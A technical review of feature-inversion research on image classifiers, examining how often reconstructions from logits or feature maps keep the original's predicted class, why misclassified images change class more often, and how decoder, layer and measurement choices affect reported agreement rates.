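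*Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) gives some later support for the visual advantage of robust classifiers. It compares a standard AlexNet with four versions trained to withstand attacks of increasing strength. Robust training improved the reconstructions, but not in proportion to the level of robustness. The study scored the reconstructions with LPIPS and two other measures of image similarity, so it doesn't show whether they would be classified the same way as the originals.

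Neukirch and colleagues found that 63% of their ResNet-50 reconstructions kept their class, but this overall rate can't show whether the rate differed between correctly classified and misclassified originals. The standard ResNet-50 has an accuracy of about 76%. At that accuracy, the 63% could come from rates of about 67.5% for correctly classified originals and 48.5% for misclassified ones, a gap of 19 points, or from a rate of 63% for both.

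The experiment's data could be used to answer the question without new reconstructions. The 10,000 reconstructed images came from the validation set, ten from each class, and ImageNet supplies the true labels. The classifier would misclassify about 2,400 of the originals, enough to measure a gap of this size to within about 2.3 points. More accurate classifiers need a larger test because they misclassify fewer images. At ConvNeXt's 86.4% accuracy, a sample of 500 would include only about 68 misclassified images.

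The 2021 experiment should be repeatable because Teterwak and colleagues have released the models they evaluated. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would provide far more than the 1,770 correctly classified originals needed to test the robust classifier's lead. A rerun could also measure recovery, which the published figures don't show.

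## Why do reconstructions of misclassified images change class more often?

The classifier's decision tends to be close on misclassified images, so almost any disturbance changes their class more often than that of correctly classified images. That alone could produce the gap, even if the decoder works equally well on every image. But the decoder may also reconstruct misclassified images less well, the reconstruction may restore the true class, and some of the "errors" may be mistakes in ImageNet's labels. The 2021 figures are consistent with all of these explanations, so most of the evidence for each comes from other experiments.

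### Close calls

In the earlier four-class example, the lynx photograph's logit for tabby cat was only 0.8 higher than its logit for lynx, so lowering the first by 0.5 and raising the second by 0.5 was enough to change its class. If the logits had been 9.0 for tabby cat and 4.0 for lynx, the same change would have left it classified as a tabby cat.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence*, proved a general rule of this kind. Write m for the margin over the runner-up and Δ for the list of changes in the logits. If the class changes, then

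m ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

An image changes class only if another class's logit gains at least the margin m on the top logit. For a logit change of size ‖Δ‖, this gain is at most √2‖Δ‖, which occurs when the two logits move by equal amounts in opposite directions and the others don't change. So a photograph with a margin of 0.8 can't change class unless its logits move by at least about 0.57. This holds for any alteration of an image, including a round trip. Logits can also move a long way without changing the class.

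Misclassified images tend to have small margins. Across 16 combinations of classifier and dataset, Kalita and Singh found that a correctly classified image had a larger margin than a misclassified one in about 87% of random pairs.

Misclassified images also lie closer to the decision boundary, the set of images for which two classes tie for the highest score. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) estimated the smallest change to each image that would alter its class. On small datasets such as Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, misclassified images needed much smaller changes than correctly classified ones, whether the network had ordinary or robust training. This may be because training penalises mistakes and so pushes the boundary towards them.

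*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) reports the same pattern for a vision transformer on ImageNet. For a ResNet-18, the median distance to the boundary was 5.3 times as large for correctly classified images as for misclassified ones. With robust training, both groups were further from the boundary and the ratio was 6.8. This fits the 2021 experiment, where the gap was nearly the same for the robust and standard classifiers.

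If misclassified images have small margins, a class that changes when the image is slightly altered should be a sign of error. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) describes an error detector based on this idea. Kalita and Singh asked whether stability provides any information that the margin doesn't. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as a 2° rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression, and counted how often the class stayed the same. In random pairs of one correctly classified and one misclassified image, the correctly classified image was more stable about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. This is well below the 87% for the margin.

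They then paired correctly classified and misclassified images with similar margins. The misclassified image's logits moved further in only 51.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is the best available evidence for the close-call explanation, because ordinary disturbances affected both groups about equally once the margin was fixed. However, the datasets had only 4 to 10 classes, and the alterations changed about 5% of predictions, whereas reconstruction changed about half or more in the ImageNet experiment.

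Errors can also be stable under reconstruction. One classifier of retinal scans recognised only 12% of those with drusen, a type of deposit, and its wrong answers for them were as stable as any others. Scans with drusen made up 8% of the training set but a quarter of the test set, so the classifier had learned to favour other diagnoses.

### How large a difference in margin is enough?

A simple model shows what the close-call explanation requires. Suppose the top class has k rivals, all at the same margin m. Reconstruction adds a random error to each margin, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. One rival fails to overtake with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If the errors are independent, the probability that none overtakes is

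agreement = Φ(m/σ)^k

With three rivals, m/σ = 0.90 gives 0.816³, or 54%, and m/σ = 0.54 gives 0.705³, or 35%, which are the robust classifier's two rates. A decoder that is equally good for both groups, with the same σ, could therefore produce the whole gap if misclassified images had margins 60% as large as the others. For the standard classifier, the m/σ values are 0.81 and 0.44, so the margins would have to be 54% as large.

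The match is not evidence for the model, because two adjustable values can fit almost any two rates. But the difference in margins required for this match is modest. If margins differed by a factor of 6.8, as Yan and Weng's distances do for the robust network, agreement for misclassified images would be only 17%. Distances in pixels don't convert directly into m/σ, so the comparison is rough.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. With a single rival, agreement could never fall below 50%, so the model needs at least two.

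| Assumption | m/σ for 54% agreement | m/σ for 35% agreement | Smaller margin as a share of the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rivals, independent errors | 0.63 | 0.23 | 37% |
| 3 rivals, independent errors | 0.90 | 0.54 | 60% |
| 10 rivals, independent errors | 1.56 | 1.28 | 82% |
| 3 rivals, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 37% |

The weakest assumption is that the errors in the margins are independent. Every margin includes the top logit, so if reconstruction lowers the logit for cat, cat's lead over every other class shrinks at once. When the errors in the individual logits are independent and equally large, the errors in any two margins have a correlation of 0.5. Four tied logits are then equally likely to come out on top, so agreement is 25%, but the formula that assumes independent margins gives 12.5%. The logits of similar classes probably also rise and fall together, as those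 for lynx and other wild cats might. And the errors may not average zero, because a blurry reconstruction could weaken the top class in most images.

### Is the decoder worse on errors?

The model gives both groups the same σ, but the decoder may have trained on relatively few misclassified images. It trained on the same photographs as its classifier, and a classifier is usually more accurate on those than on new ones. If the classifier were right on 90% of the training photographs and 70% of the test photographs, misclassified images would make up 10% of the decoder's training set but 30% of its test set. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection* avoided a similar mismatch by training its detector on images that were not used to train the classifier.

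The two groups of reconstructions look equally good, which is evidence against a large difference in quality, but a picture can look right and still lack what the classifier needs. In *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) discuss an earlier decoder whose faces resembled the originals, although a classifier identified fewer than 2% of them correctly. They attribute this to the pixel error used in training, which rewards a decoder for getting large areas right even when it misses the small details that determine the class. The ImageNet decoder didn't use pixel error, so the 2% figure isn't evidence about its quality, but someone judging its reconstructions by eye can also overlook missing details.

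Other tests in the 2021 paper give mixed evidence on how well the decoder handles unfamiliar logits. With the robust classifier, the decoder could reconstruct handwritten digits and clothing, although it had been trained only on ImageNet. But when Teterwak and colleagues rotated photographs by 90 degrees, the reconstructions preserved textures and badly distorted animals. The classifier, the decoder or both could be responsible.

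The logits' overall size may matter too. Multiplying all the robust classifier's logits by a constant between about 0.5 and 2 changed almost only the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructions. If misclassified photographs have smaller logits overall, their reconstructions may be paler and blurrier, and so harder to classify. More training wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the decoder would be correctly reproducing the low contrast and blur that usually go with small logits.

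### Does the true class come back?

A reconstruction may also lose whatever caused the error. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a lynx as a tabby because a shadow looks like a tabby's stripes. If the decoder leaves out the shadow but keeps the lynx, the classifier may label the reconstruction correctly.

A different view of the same photograph often corrects a classifier's error. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled*, took correctly labelled ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified and tried 324 zoomed crops of each. For 90% of the photographs, the network predicted the right label on at least one crop. But 324 attempts make a match with any given label more likely, and a reconstruction allows only one. When the ImageNet label was itself wrong, the network still predicted it on at least one crop for 78% of the photographs it had "misclassified".

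Kalita and Singh tested 14 classifiers on images with added noise and found that checking whether a prediction changed after slight blurring detected errors better than the margin did. A prediction that changed had probably depended on the noise. Reconstruction also smooths away detail, so it may correct errors in the same way. On clean images, which are closer to ImageNet's photographs, adding their stability scores to the margin barely improved error detection.

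A return to the true class doesn't prove this effect, because the true class is often one of the close rivals. In the three-rival model, 65% of misclassified images change class. If the true class is always one of the three rivals, about 22% of the misclassified images return to it by chance.

### Are the errors really errors?

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, and any other answer counts as wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect, 33.3% of the photographs had several valid labels, and 3.8% contained nothing from the 1,000 classes.

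Labelling problems are more common among misclassified images. Guo found wrong labels on 28% of the photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, compared with 11.1% overall. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) found that missing labels for other objects explain up to 60% of a model's errors. One photograph labelled "ox" also shows a barn and a fence, so the answer "barn" would count as a mistake.

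Photographs of several objects could also widen the gap, because their top classes may be nearly tied. In a photograph of an ox, a barn and a fence, all three classes may have high logits. Reconstructions often change the position and number of objects, so the leading class can easily switch.

Wrong labels could instead narrow the gap, because some correct classifications would be counted as errors. If 28% of the robust classifier's errors were of this kind and kept their class 54% of the time, as correct classifications do, the genuine errors would need to keep theirs only 28% of the time to give the observed 35% overall. The true gap would then be 26 points instead of 19. That estimate is probably too high, because mislabelled photographs are also difficult. Even with corrected labels, the ordinary classifiers that Volkov and colleagues tested were right on only 29% to 37% of them.

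Small objects cause a related problem. Volkov and colleagues' annotators first tried to label everything visible, but stopped labelling objects a few dozen pixels in size that they could recognise only from context. An object 35 pixels wide in a 224-pixel photograph is 10 pixels wide at the 64-pixel size used in the 2021 experiment. The classifier has little information about such an object in the original image, and the decoder may lose what there is.

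### Tests that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | Agreement for errors at equal margins | Where changed reconstructions go |
|---|---|---|
| Close calls | Same as for correct classifications | Close rivals |
| Decoder less practised on errors | Lower | Close rivals and unrelated classes |
| True content restored | Lower | The true class, more often than margins predict |
| Several objects in one photograph | Same or lower | Other objects in the photograph |

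The most informative test compares correct and wrong classifications with the same margin. Kalita and Singh's method would work here, sorting the originals into ten groups by margin and comparing the two agreement rates within each group. The comparison should match the margins over several leading rivals, not just the runner-up, because in the model an image with m/σ = 0.54 has a 71% chance of keeping its class with one rival and 35% with three.

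Another test applies noise or blur to the original images instead of reconstructing them, at a strength that lets correctly classified images keep their class 54% of the time. If misclassified images given the same treatment keep theirs about 35% of the time, the gap doesn't depend on anything specific to reconstruction. If they keep it 45% of the time, something about reconstruction must account for the other 10 points.

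"The same treatment" has to mean the same effect on the classifier, because the size of a pixel change can be a poor guide to its effect on predictions. In Kalita and Singh's tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, increasing brightness changed pixel values twice as much as JPEG compression did, but it changed only 2.8% of predictions, while JPEG compression changed 21.7%. Several kinds of disturbance would also be worth trying, since none distorts a picture exactly as a decoder does.

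Counting how often reconstructions return to the true class requires a baseline. One baseline comes from matching each misclassified image whose runner-up is the true class with a correctly classified image that has the same margins. If only the margins matter, both groups should move to the runner-up equally often. If 40% of the misclassified images moved to the runner-up and only 25% of the correctly classified ones did, the 15-point difference would suggest that reconstruction restores true content.

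To test whether the decoder's training contributes to the gap, researchers could train a classifier on half of ImageNet's training photographs, then train one decoder on the same half and another on the unused half. A smaller gap with the second decoder would suggest that the first saw too few misclassified images in training. To test whether the labels contribute, researchers could repeat the comparison on the 28,685 validation photographs for which Volkov and colleagues found a single class that matched the original label.

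### Bad boundaries or a bad description?

Teterwak and colleagues blamed the errors on "flawed decision boundaries rather than a semantically flawed embedding". The embedding here is the logits, the classifier's internal description of the image. The faithful reconstructions do show that information about the true content reached the logits, because the decoder's only other input is random numbers.

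The conclusion about boundaries is less secure. If a boundary is badly placed, some rule other than picking the highest logit could get the right answer from the same logits without causing as many new errors. Adding 1 to every lynx logit would correct the lynx photograph whose lynx logit was 0.8 below its tabby cat logit, but it would also misclassify any tabby cat photograph whose tabby cat logit was less than 1 above its lynx logit. A direct test would be to train a new final layer on the logits or features and check whether accuracy improves on new images. Even a perfect reconstruction can't replace this test, because a decoder is a large network and may use patterns in the logits that no simple boundary could.

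*DARCCC* (2018) describes another decoder whose reconstructions resemble the wrongly predicted class. The paper used a capsule network, which keeps a separate block of values for each class, and reconstructed images from the predicted class's block alone. After an attack made the network classify a 6 as a 1, the reconstruction looked more like a 1. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) also used such mismatches between an image and its reconstruction to detect attacks.

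This doesn't contradict the ImageNet result, because that decoder receives the logits for all 1,000 classes. When *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks* (2021) decoded the correct class's block instead, most misclassified images produced a meaningful picture, so the true class was still present in the description. However, people also found these images ambiguous.

The attacked images in the 2021 experiment support the claim only for the robust classifier, whose reconstructions kept the original content. The attack, the fast gradient sign method, works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's loss, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. The standard classifier's reconstructions sometimes lost the original content, as with the fire engine, so in those cases the attack had either damaged the description itself or produced logits that the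 decoder couldn't decode correctly. If the description was damaged, a better boundary might not be enough to correct the error.

The close-call explanation is also limited because attacks can make a classifier confident in a wrong answer. When Kalita and Singh used a stronger attack that takes many small steps, the classifiers were usually more confident about the attacked images than about clean ones. A score based mainly on stability under mild alterations still distinguished the two in 83% of random pairs. An attack designed to produce stable classifications as well could evade this check, but its strongest form changed the class in fewer than 10% of attempts.

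The correct–incorrect gap provides little evidence for or against the claim about boundaries. An image could be borderline because the boundary is slightly out of place, or because the description mixes features of a lynx and a tabby cat. The gap does make it less likely that most errors are cases where the classifier clearly detects the wrong object, since those classifications should be about as stable as correct ones. The rate at which reconstructions return to the true class would be more informative. If it were well above the matched baseline, the logits must have preserved enough information about the lynx for the same classifier to recognise it, which would support the claim.

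*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs* (2025) tried to separate the two kinds of error by translating a ResNet-18's features into those of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. If CLIP classified the translated features correctly but the ResNet got the image wrong, the study attributed the error to the ResNet's final stage. If CLIP classified the original image correctly but not the translated features, the study attributed the error to the features. It counted 84 errors of the first kind and 61 of the second. The method may attribute too many errors to the final stage, because it attributed more to that stage even when the researchers had deliberately damaged the earlier layers. It still traced about four in ten errors to the features, so bad boundaries are unlikely to explain them all.

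## How much does agreement depend on the layer and the decoder?

An agreement rate applies to a particular combination of classifier, layer and decoder. Changing only the decoder can move the rate by more than 50 percentage points, and changing the layer can have as large an effect. The 2021 figures for ResNet-152 therefore apply to images reconstructed from its logits by one particular decoder.

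### AlexNet, layer by layer

In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi measured agreement, which they called classification consistency, for every layer of AlexNet, using the first 100 images of ImageNet's validation set. In this version of their search, a number C multiplies the feature error instead of the image prior, so a small C means a strong prior. They tried C values of 1, 20, 100 and 300.

The best value of C depended on the layer. Early layers needed a large C, because a strong image prior blurred away details that those layers still record. A strong prior still worked for the deepest layers, and people found the resulting pictures easier to interpret. Mahendran and Vedaldi used 300 for the first three convolutional layers, 100 for the fourth, 20 for the fifth and 1 for everything after that. With these values, consistency stayed above 0.8 in most cases. If they had used C = 1 throughout,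 the early layers would have looked hard to invert, even though they keep the most information about the image.

These rates are approximate, since a rate of 80% on 100 images has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. The search had an advantage over a trained decoder because it reduced the feature error separately for each image.

### A diffusion model working from the last feature map

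Neukirch and colleagues used a much stronger image generator. Their decoder, FeatInv, is built on a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture emerges. They kept the pretrained model's weights fixed and added a ControlNet, a trainable copy of some of its layers whose output is added to that of the originals. For ResNet-50, a round trip works like this:

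1. ResNet-50 computes its last feature map from the original.
2. The program enlarges the map from 7 by 7 to 32 by 32 positions by interpolation.
3. A small convolutional network converts the 2,048 values at each position into 320 new ones, the format that the generator uses internally.
4. The ControlNet uses these values to steer the generator through 50 steps of noise removal. The text prompt is the same for every image and names no object.
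5. The program resizes the finished picture, and ResNet-50 classifies it.

In training, the decoder saw noisy versions of ImageNet photographs together with their feature maps, and learned to predict the noise. The training objective did not reward the decoder for preserving the image's class.

Neukirch and colleagues also trained decoders on pooled features. They copied the averaged values to every position so the rest of the process could stay the same. They tested the classifiers ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and SwinV2 (a vision transformer) on 10,000 validation photographs.

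| Classifier | Feature map, top-1 match | Feature map, top-5 match | Pooled features, top-1 match | Pooled features, top-5 match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 87% | 22% | 47% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 94% | 18% | 42% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 95% | 23% | 47% |

Pooling lowered the top-1 match rate by 41 to 58 points, although ResNet-50 computes its class from the pooled features alone. It also moved ConvNeXt from second place to last among the classifiers. With 10,000 images, the standard error of each rate is at most about 0.5 points, so the random choice of photographs can't explain these changes.

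The two conditions also differed in guidance scale, which controls how strongly the text prompt influences the picture. Neukirch and colleagues chose 1.75 for feature maps and 8 for pooled features because those values gave the best FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). This difference probably didn't cause the drop, because in their tests with ConvNeXt, pooled features gave worse FID and feature similarity than feature maps at every guidance scale.

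The reason the newer classifiers do better with feature maps is less clear. Neukirch and colleagues mainly credit the features themselves. Higher accuracy could contribute, but its effect should be small. At the earlier example's rates of 67.5% for correctly classified originals and 48.5% for misclassified ones, raising ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 86.4% would increase its overall rate only from 63% to about 65%.

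Input size may matter more. SwinV2 takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, which gives a 12 by 12 feature map with almost three times as many positions as ResNet-50's. Training may matter too, since a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe reached 68%.

### What happens at deeper layers

Some recent inversion research comes from work on privacy. In split inference, a phone or camera runs the first layers of a network on a photograph and sends the features to a server, which runs the rest. In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) tested how well an outsider who intercepts the features could rebuild the photograph.

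Their decoder, FIA-Flow, has two trained parts. The first converts the features into the compressed code that an image autoencoder would produce for the original photograph. The second corrects this code so that it resembles the codes of real photographs, and the autoencoder then turns the corrected code into a picture. They trained it on only 4,096 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others.

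Ren and colleagues measured how often a ResNet-50 gave the reconstruction its true label, which isn't quite an agreement rate. Rathjens and colleagues also used true labels when they inverted Swin, an earlier version of SwinV2. Both networks process an image in four stages.

| Features taken after | ResNet-50, FIA-Flow | Swin, decoder trained in modules | Swin, decoder trained end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
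| Stage 1 | 71.3% | 83% | 84% |
| Stage 2 | 71.0% | 81% | 80% |
| Stage 3 | 69.8% | 66% | 49% |
| Stage 4 | 36.8% | 46% | 17% |

For ResNet-50, accuracy hardly changes over the first three stages and then nearly halves. The images' PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy where higher is better, falls from 30.0 to 26.3 decibels between the first stage and the third, so the detail lost there evidently had little effect on classification. For Swin, accuracy starts to fall earlier, and how steeply it falls depends on the decoder.

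Results can differ between models even when the same layer is inverted. Rathjens and colleagues inverted the final encoder output of two vision transformers with the same architecture but different training. Accuracy on the reconstructions was 60% for the original ViT and 67% for DeiT III.

### The same layer with different decoders

The two Swin decoders have the same architecture, so the difference between 46% and 17% at stage 4 comes from how Rathjens and colleagues trained them. For the modular decoder, they trained a small inverse for each stage separately, then chained the inverses together. They trained all parts of the end-to-end decoder together to recover the original pixels.

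The end-to-end decoder had about 40% less squared pixel error at stage 4, but its pictures were much harder to classify. Rathjens and colleagues attribute this to the averaging that pixel error encourages, which leads the end-to-end decoder to fill uncertain areas with a structureless grey. The modular decoder has to produce plausible features at each intermediate stage, and these lead to more recognisable objects. This advantage didn't hold for ViT, where both methods gave 60%.

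Ren and colleagues compared five methods on the last feature map of ResNet-50, the same layer that FeatInv uses.

| Method | PSNR | Accuracy on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi's search | 13.55 | 0.0% |
| Deep image prior | 13.60 | 27.3% |
| Self-guided deep image prior | 11.59 | 8.1% |
| FIA-Align | 20.36 | 4.4% |
| FIA-Flow | 20.31 | 36.8% |

FIA-Align is FIA-Flow without the correction step. The step barely changes pixel accuracy but raises classification accuracy from 4.4% to 36.8%. Deep image prior, another search method, adjusts the weights of an untrained image-producing network instead of the pixels themselves. Its classification accuracy is 23 points higher than FIA-Align's, despite a far lower PSNR.

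The 0.0% for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search is surprising given their own results on AlexNet. Ren and colleagues also got 0.0% when they applied the search to AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, but they classified the pictures with a ResNet-50, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi used AlexNet itself in 2016. The change of classifier can't be the whole explanation, because a ResNet-50 also classified the pictures made from ResNet-50's features. A picture that closely matched ResNet-50's last feature map would normally be given the original class again, so the search probably failed to find a close match. The 0.0% may be due more to the settings of the search than to the method.

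The amount of training data had a smaller effect. Reducing the training set from 4,096 photographs to 128 lowered FIA-Flow's accuracy from 36.8% to 27.7%. Accuracy was higher with 256 photographs (31.1%) than with 1,024 (27.7%), but this could be chance, because each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Changing even a small part of a decoder can greatly affect agreement. Neukirch and colleagues replaced the interpolation and small convolutional network in FeatInv with a Perceiver, which uses attention to combine information from any position in the feature map. With the same classifier, layer and image generator, the top-1 match for SwinV2 fell from 81% to 55%, although they had expected the Perceiver to suit a transformer. This 26-point drop is larger than the difference between SwinV2 and ResNet-50 in their main comparison.

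### Measures that rank decoders differently

Decoders are hard to compare across separate studies because the studies differ in so many ways. In November 2026, Perera and colleagues reduced this problem by retraining several decoders on the same 68,410 ImageNet images and testing them on another 4,474, all at 512 by 512 pixels. They used the features of five networks: ConvNeXt, Swin and three networks trained for purposes other than ordinary classification.

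Their own decoder first predicts the average of the images that could have produced the features, and how those images vary around it. It then draws a random starting point from this prediction and moves that point towards a natural image in small steps, using the features at every step. FIA-Flow, by contrast, uses the features only to choose its starting point.

Perera and colleagues scored the reconstructions in several ways. Feature distance is the cosine distance between the network's features for the reconstruction and for the original. CLIP agreement is the agreement rate when CLIP classifies both images. These are the results for Swin:

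| Decoder | Feature distance (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | CLIP agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIA-Align | 0.667 | 0.411 | 52.49 | 50.6% |
| FeatInv | 0.654 | 0.301 | 7.08 | 75.1% |
| FIA-Flow, 1 step | 0.567 | 0.181 | 5.80 | 79.4% |
| FIA-Flow, 5 steps | 0.566 | 0.168 | 4.25 | 80.4% |
| Perera and colleagues | 0.591 | 0.159 | 3.88 | 81.4% |

FIA-Flow has the lowest feature distance, but the new decoder has the best LPIPS, FID and CLIP agreement. Its lead in agreement is small. If we treat the two sets of reconstructions as independent, the 2-point lead over one-step FIA-Flow has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 3.6 points, and the 1-point lead over the five-step version could be chance.

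The conflict is much clearer between FIA-Align and FeatInv, whose feature distances differ by only 0.013 but whose CLIP agreement differs by almost 25 points. Cosine distance doesn't weight features by how much they matter for the class. CLIP receives only the picture, so a blurry image with roughly the right Swin features can still have low CLIP agreement.

Feature distance is even less useful for comparing networks. With the new decoder, the distance is 0.052 for ConvNeXt and 0.591 for Swin, yet CLIP agreement is slightly higher for Swin (81.4% against 80.6%). The conflict between FIA-Flow and the new decoder occurs only on Swin. On the other four networks, the new decoder has the lowest feature distance or ties for it.

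In this comparison, CLIP agreement depended far more on the decoder than on the network. With the new decoder, it varied by about 2 percentage points across the five networks. On ConvNeXt, it ranged from 24.1% with the weakest decoder to 80.6% with the strongest.

Compressing the features can also make them harder to invert without much effect on the classifier. Perera and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to ConvNeXt's features, which lowered its accuracy by only 0.8 points. They then retrained their decoder on the compressed features and checked whether a separate model found the same object outlines in the reconstructions as in the originals. The score on this test fell from 65.9% to 37.7%.

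### Rates from different studies

The table includes the 2021 rates for comparison.

| Study | Classifier and layer | Image size in pixels | Test images | What the reconstruction's class has to match | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | AlexNet, each layer | AlexNet's input size | 100 | AlexNet's class for the original | Above 80% in most cases |
| Teterwak and colleagues | Robust ResNet-152, logits | 64 | 500 | The classifier's class for the original | 54% if the original was correctly classified, 35% if not |
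| Neukirch and colleagues | ResNet-50, last feature map | 256, resized to 224 | 10,000 | The classifier's class for the original | 63% |
| Neukirch and colleagues | ResNet-50, pooled features | 256, resized to 224 | 10,000 | The classifier's class for the original | 22% |
| Neukirch and colleagues | SwinV2, last feature map | 256, resized to 384 | 10,000 | The classifier's class for the original | 81% |
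| Rathjens and colleagues | Swin, last stage | Swin's input size | ImageNet validation set | True label | 46% (modular), 17% (end to end) |
| Ren and colleagues | ResNet-50, last feature map | Not given in the main text | 1,000 | True label | 36.8% |
| Perera and colleagues | Swin, feature map | 512 | 4,474 | CLIP's class for the original, with CLIP also classifying the reconstruction | 81.4% |

These rows can't be ranked, even where the classifier and layer are the same. FeatInv's 63% and FIA-Flow's 36.8% both come from ResNet-50's last feature map, but FeatInv's figure measures agreement with the classifier's original prediction, while FIA-Flow's measures agreement with the true label.

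Suppose ResNet-50 classified 76 of every 100 originals correctly, and 63 of the 100 reconstructions kept the class it gave their originals. If those 63 included all 24 misclassified images, only 39 reconstructions would have the right label. If they included none, and all 24 changed to their true class, 87 would. Measured the same way as FIA-Flow's, FeatInv's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 39% to 87%, which is about 2 to 50 points higher than FIA-Flow's. FeatInv also trained on the full ImageNet training set, about 300 times as many photographs as FIA-Flow used.

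The two rates of about 81% are no easier to compare. SwinV2 classified its own reconstructions, whereas CLIP classified Swin's.

Image size can even reverse the ranking of two inversion methods. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* compares a new method with Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide. With the photographs enlarged to 224 pixels, the older decoder had the better LPIPS, 0.677 against 0.952. When the same reconstructions were scored at 32 pixels, the new method had the better score, 0.476 against 0.560. Resizing can also change a predicted class, although LPIPS doesn't measure that.

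## Can a reconstruction keep its class without resembling the original?

A reconstruction can keep its class without resembling the original, because a classifier can assign the same class to very different images. The agreement rate measures only how often the original and its reconstruction get the same class, so a decoder could score 100% while losing everything about the original except its predicted class.

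### A decoder with one stored picture per class

Suppose a decoder stores 1,000 photographs, one for each ImageNet class, and the classifier labels each one correctly. The decoder outputs the photograph for the class with the highest logit. If it receives a feature map instead of logits, it first applies a copy of the classifier's last layer.

Every reconstruction then keeps its class. The agreement rate is 100% for both correctly classified and misclassified originals, so the correct–incorrect gap is zero. When the classifier misclassifies a lynx as a tabby cat, the decoder outputs its stored photograph of a tabby. The output looks natural because it is a photograph, but it preserves only the original's predicted class, which takes about 10 bits to specify.

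This decoder would produce a gap if it picked a class at random, with the softmax probabilities as the odds, instead of always using the top class. The agreement rate would then equal the average probability of the top class. For the lynx photograph, the decoder would output a tabby 68% of the time and a lynx 31% of the time, and each lynx would count as a recovery. If the top class had an average probability of 54% for correctly classified originals and 35% for misclassified ones, this decoder would match the robust classifier's two rates in the 2021 experiment. The decoder that Teterwak and colleagues trained clearly doesn't work like this, since its pictures share colours and textures with their originals, but the agreement rates alone couldn't rule it out.

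### Odd pictures that keep their class

Gradient search produces pictures that fail to resemble the original in a different way. Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed that even "visually odd" pictures from the deepest layers kept the class of their originals. Agreement was high for most layers of AlexNet, so these were not rare exceptions.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted a late layer of VGG-VD, a deeper network, several times for the same photograph. For a spoonbill and a monkey, the results contained several copies of the animal or its parts, at different positions and sizes. The monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the original, and the patches of colour in an abstract painting were about 70% larger. They concluded that the deepest layers treat an original and a scrambled set of its parts as equivalent.

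They wanted pictures that differ from the original but have the same features, because the differences show what the classifier ignores. A picture that keeps its class without resembling the original can therefore be useful for studying the classifier. It becomes a problem only when someone takes the matching class as evidence that the picture is a good copy.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* describes artificial images, called model metamers, made by a gradient search that starts from white noise and matches a natural image's activations at one chosen layer. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of random pairs of natural images match each other. The network also had to give the metamer the same class as the original, so the agreement rate was 100% by design.

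People then sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They did well on metamers from early layers but little better than guessing on those from the latest layers of five standard ImageNet networks, and their wrong answers for these late-layer metamers showed no reliable pattern. Many of these images look like noise. Their activations typically had a correlation close to 1 with those of the original, so poor matching doesn't explain the result.

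Robust training made the metamers easier to recognise, though those from late layers were still harder than natural images. Penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels also helped with AlexNet, but less than robust training did. The researchers usually left out such penalties because an image prior can hide how far a network's invariances differ from a person's.

The same caution applies to learned inversions, because a decoder's image prior means it will rarely output anything like white noise, even if the classifier would assign that noise the same class as the original.

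### Different pictures with identical logits

Comparing all 1,000 probabilities would distinguish the stored tabby from the original, but a picture that doesn't resemble the original can still pass that comparison.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that can run exactly in reverse. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers. The first 1,000 are the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest when it chooses a class. Write F for the network, z_s for the logits and z_n for the ignored numbers. To make a new image, they took the logits from image A and the ignored numbers from image B, then ran the network backwards:

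x* = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B)

The result looks like B but has exactly the same logits as A, so its class and all 1,000 probabilities are also the same as A's. Jacobsen and colleagues could combine almost any visible content with any set of logits this way. Their classifier was reasonably good, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50 and 30.4% for ResNet-18.

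Ordinary classifiers can't run in reverse, so for a ResNet-152 the researchers used gradient descent to change one image until its logits approximately matched another's. Again, the changed image still looked like the one they started with. Teterwak and colleagues also used a ResNet-152.

Such an image meets two conditions. Let G be the classifier's output, or the activations of one of its layers, and let o be an ideal judge, such as a person. Then

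G(x*) = G(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

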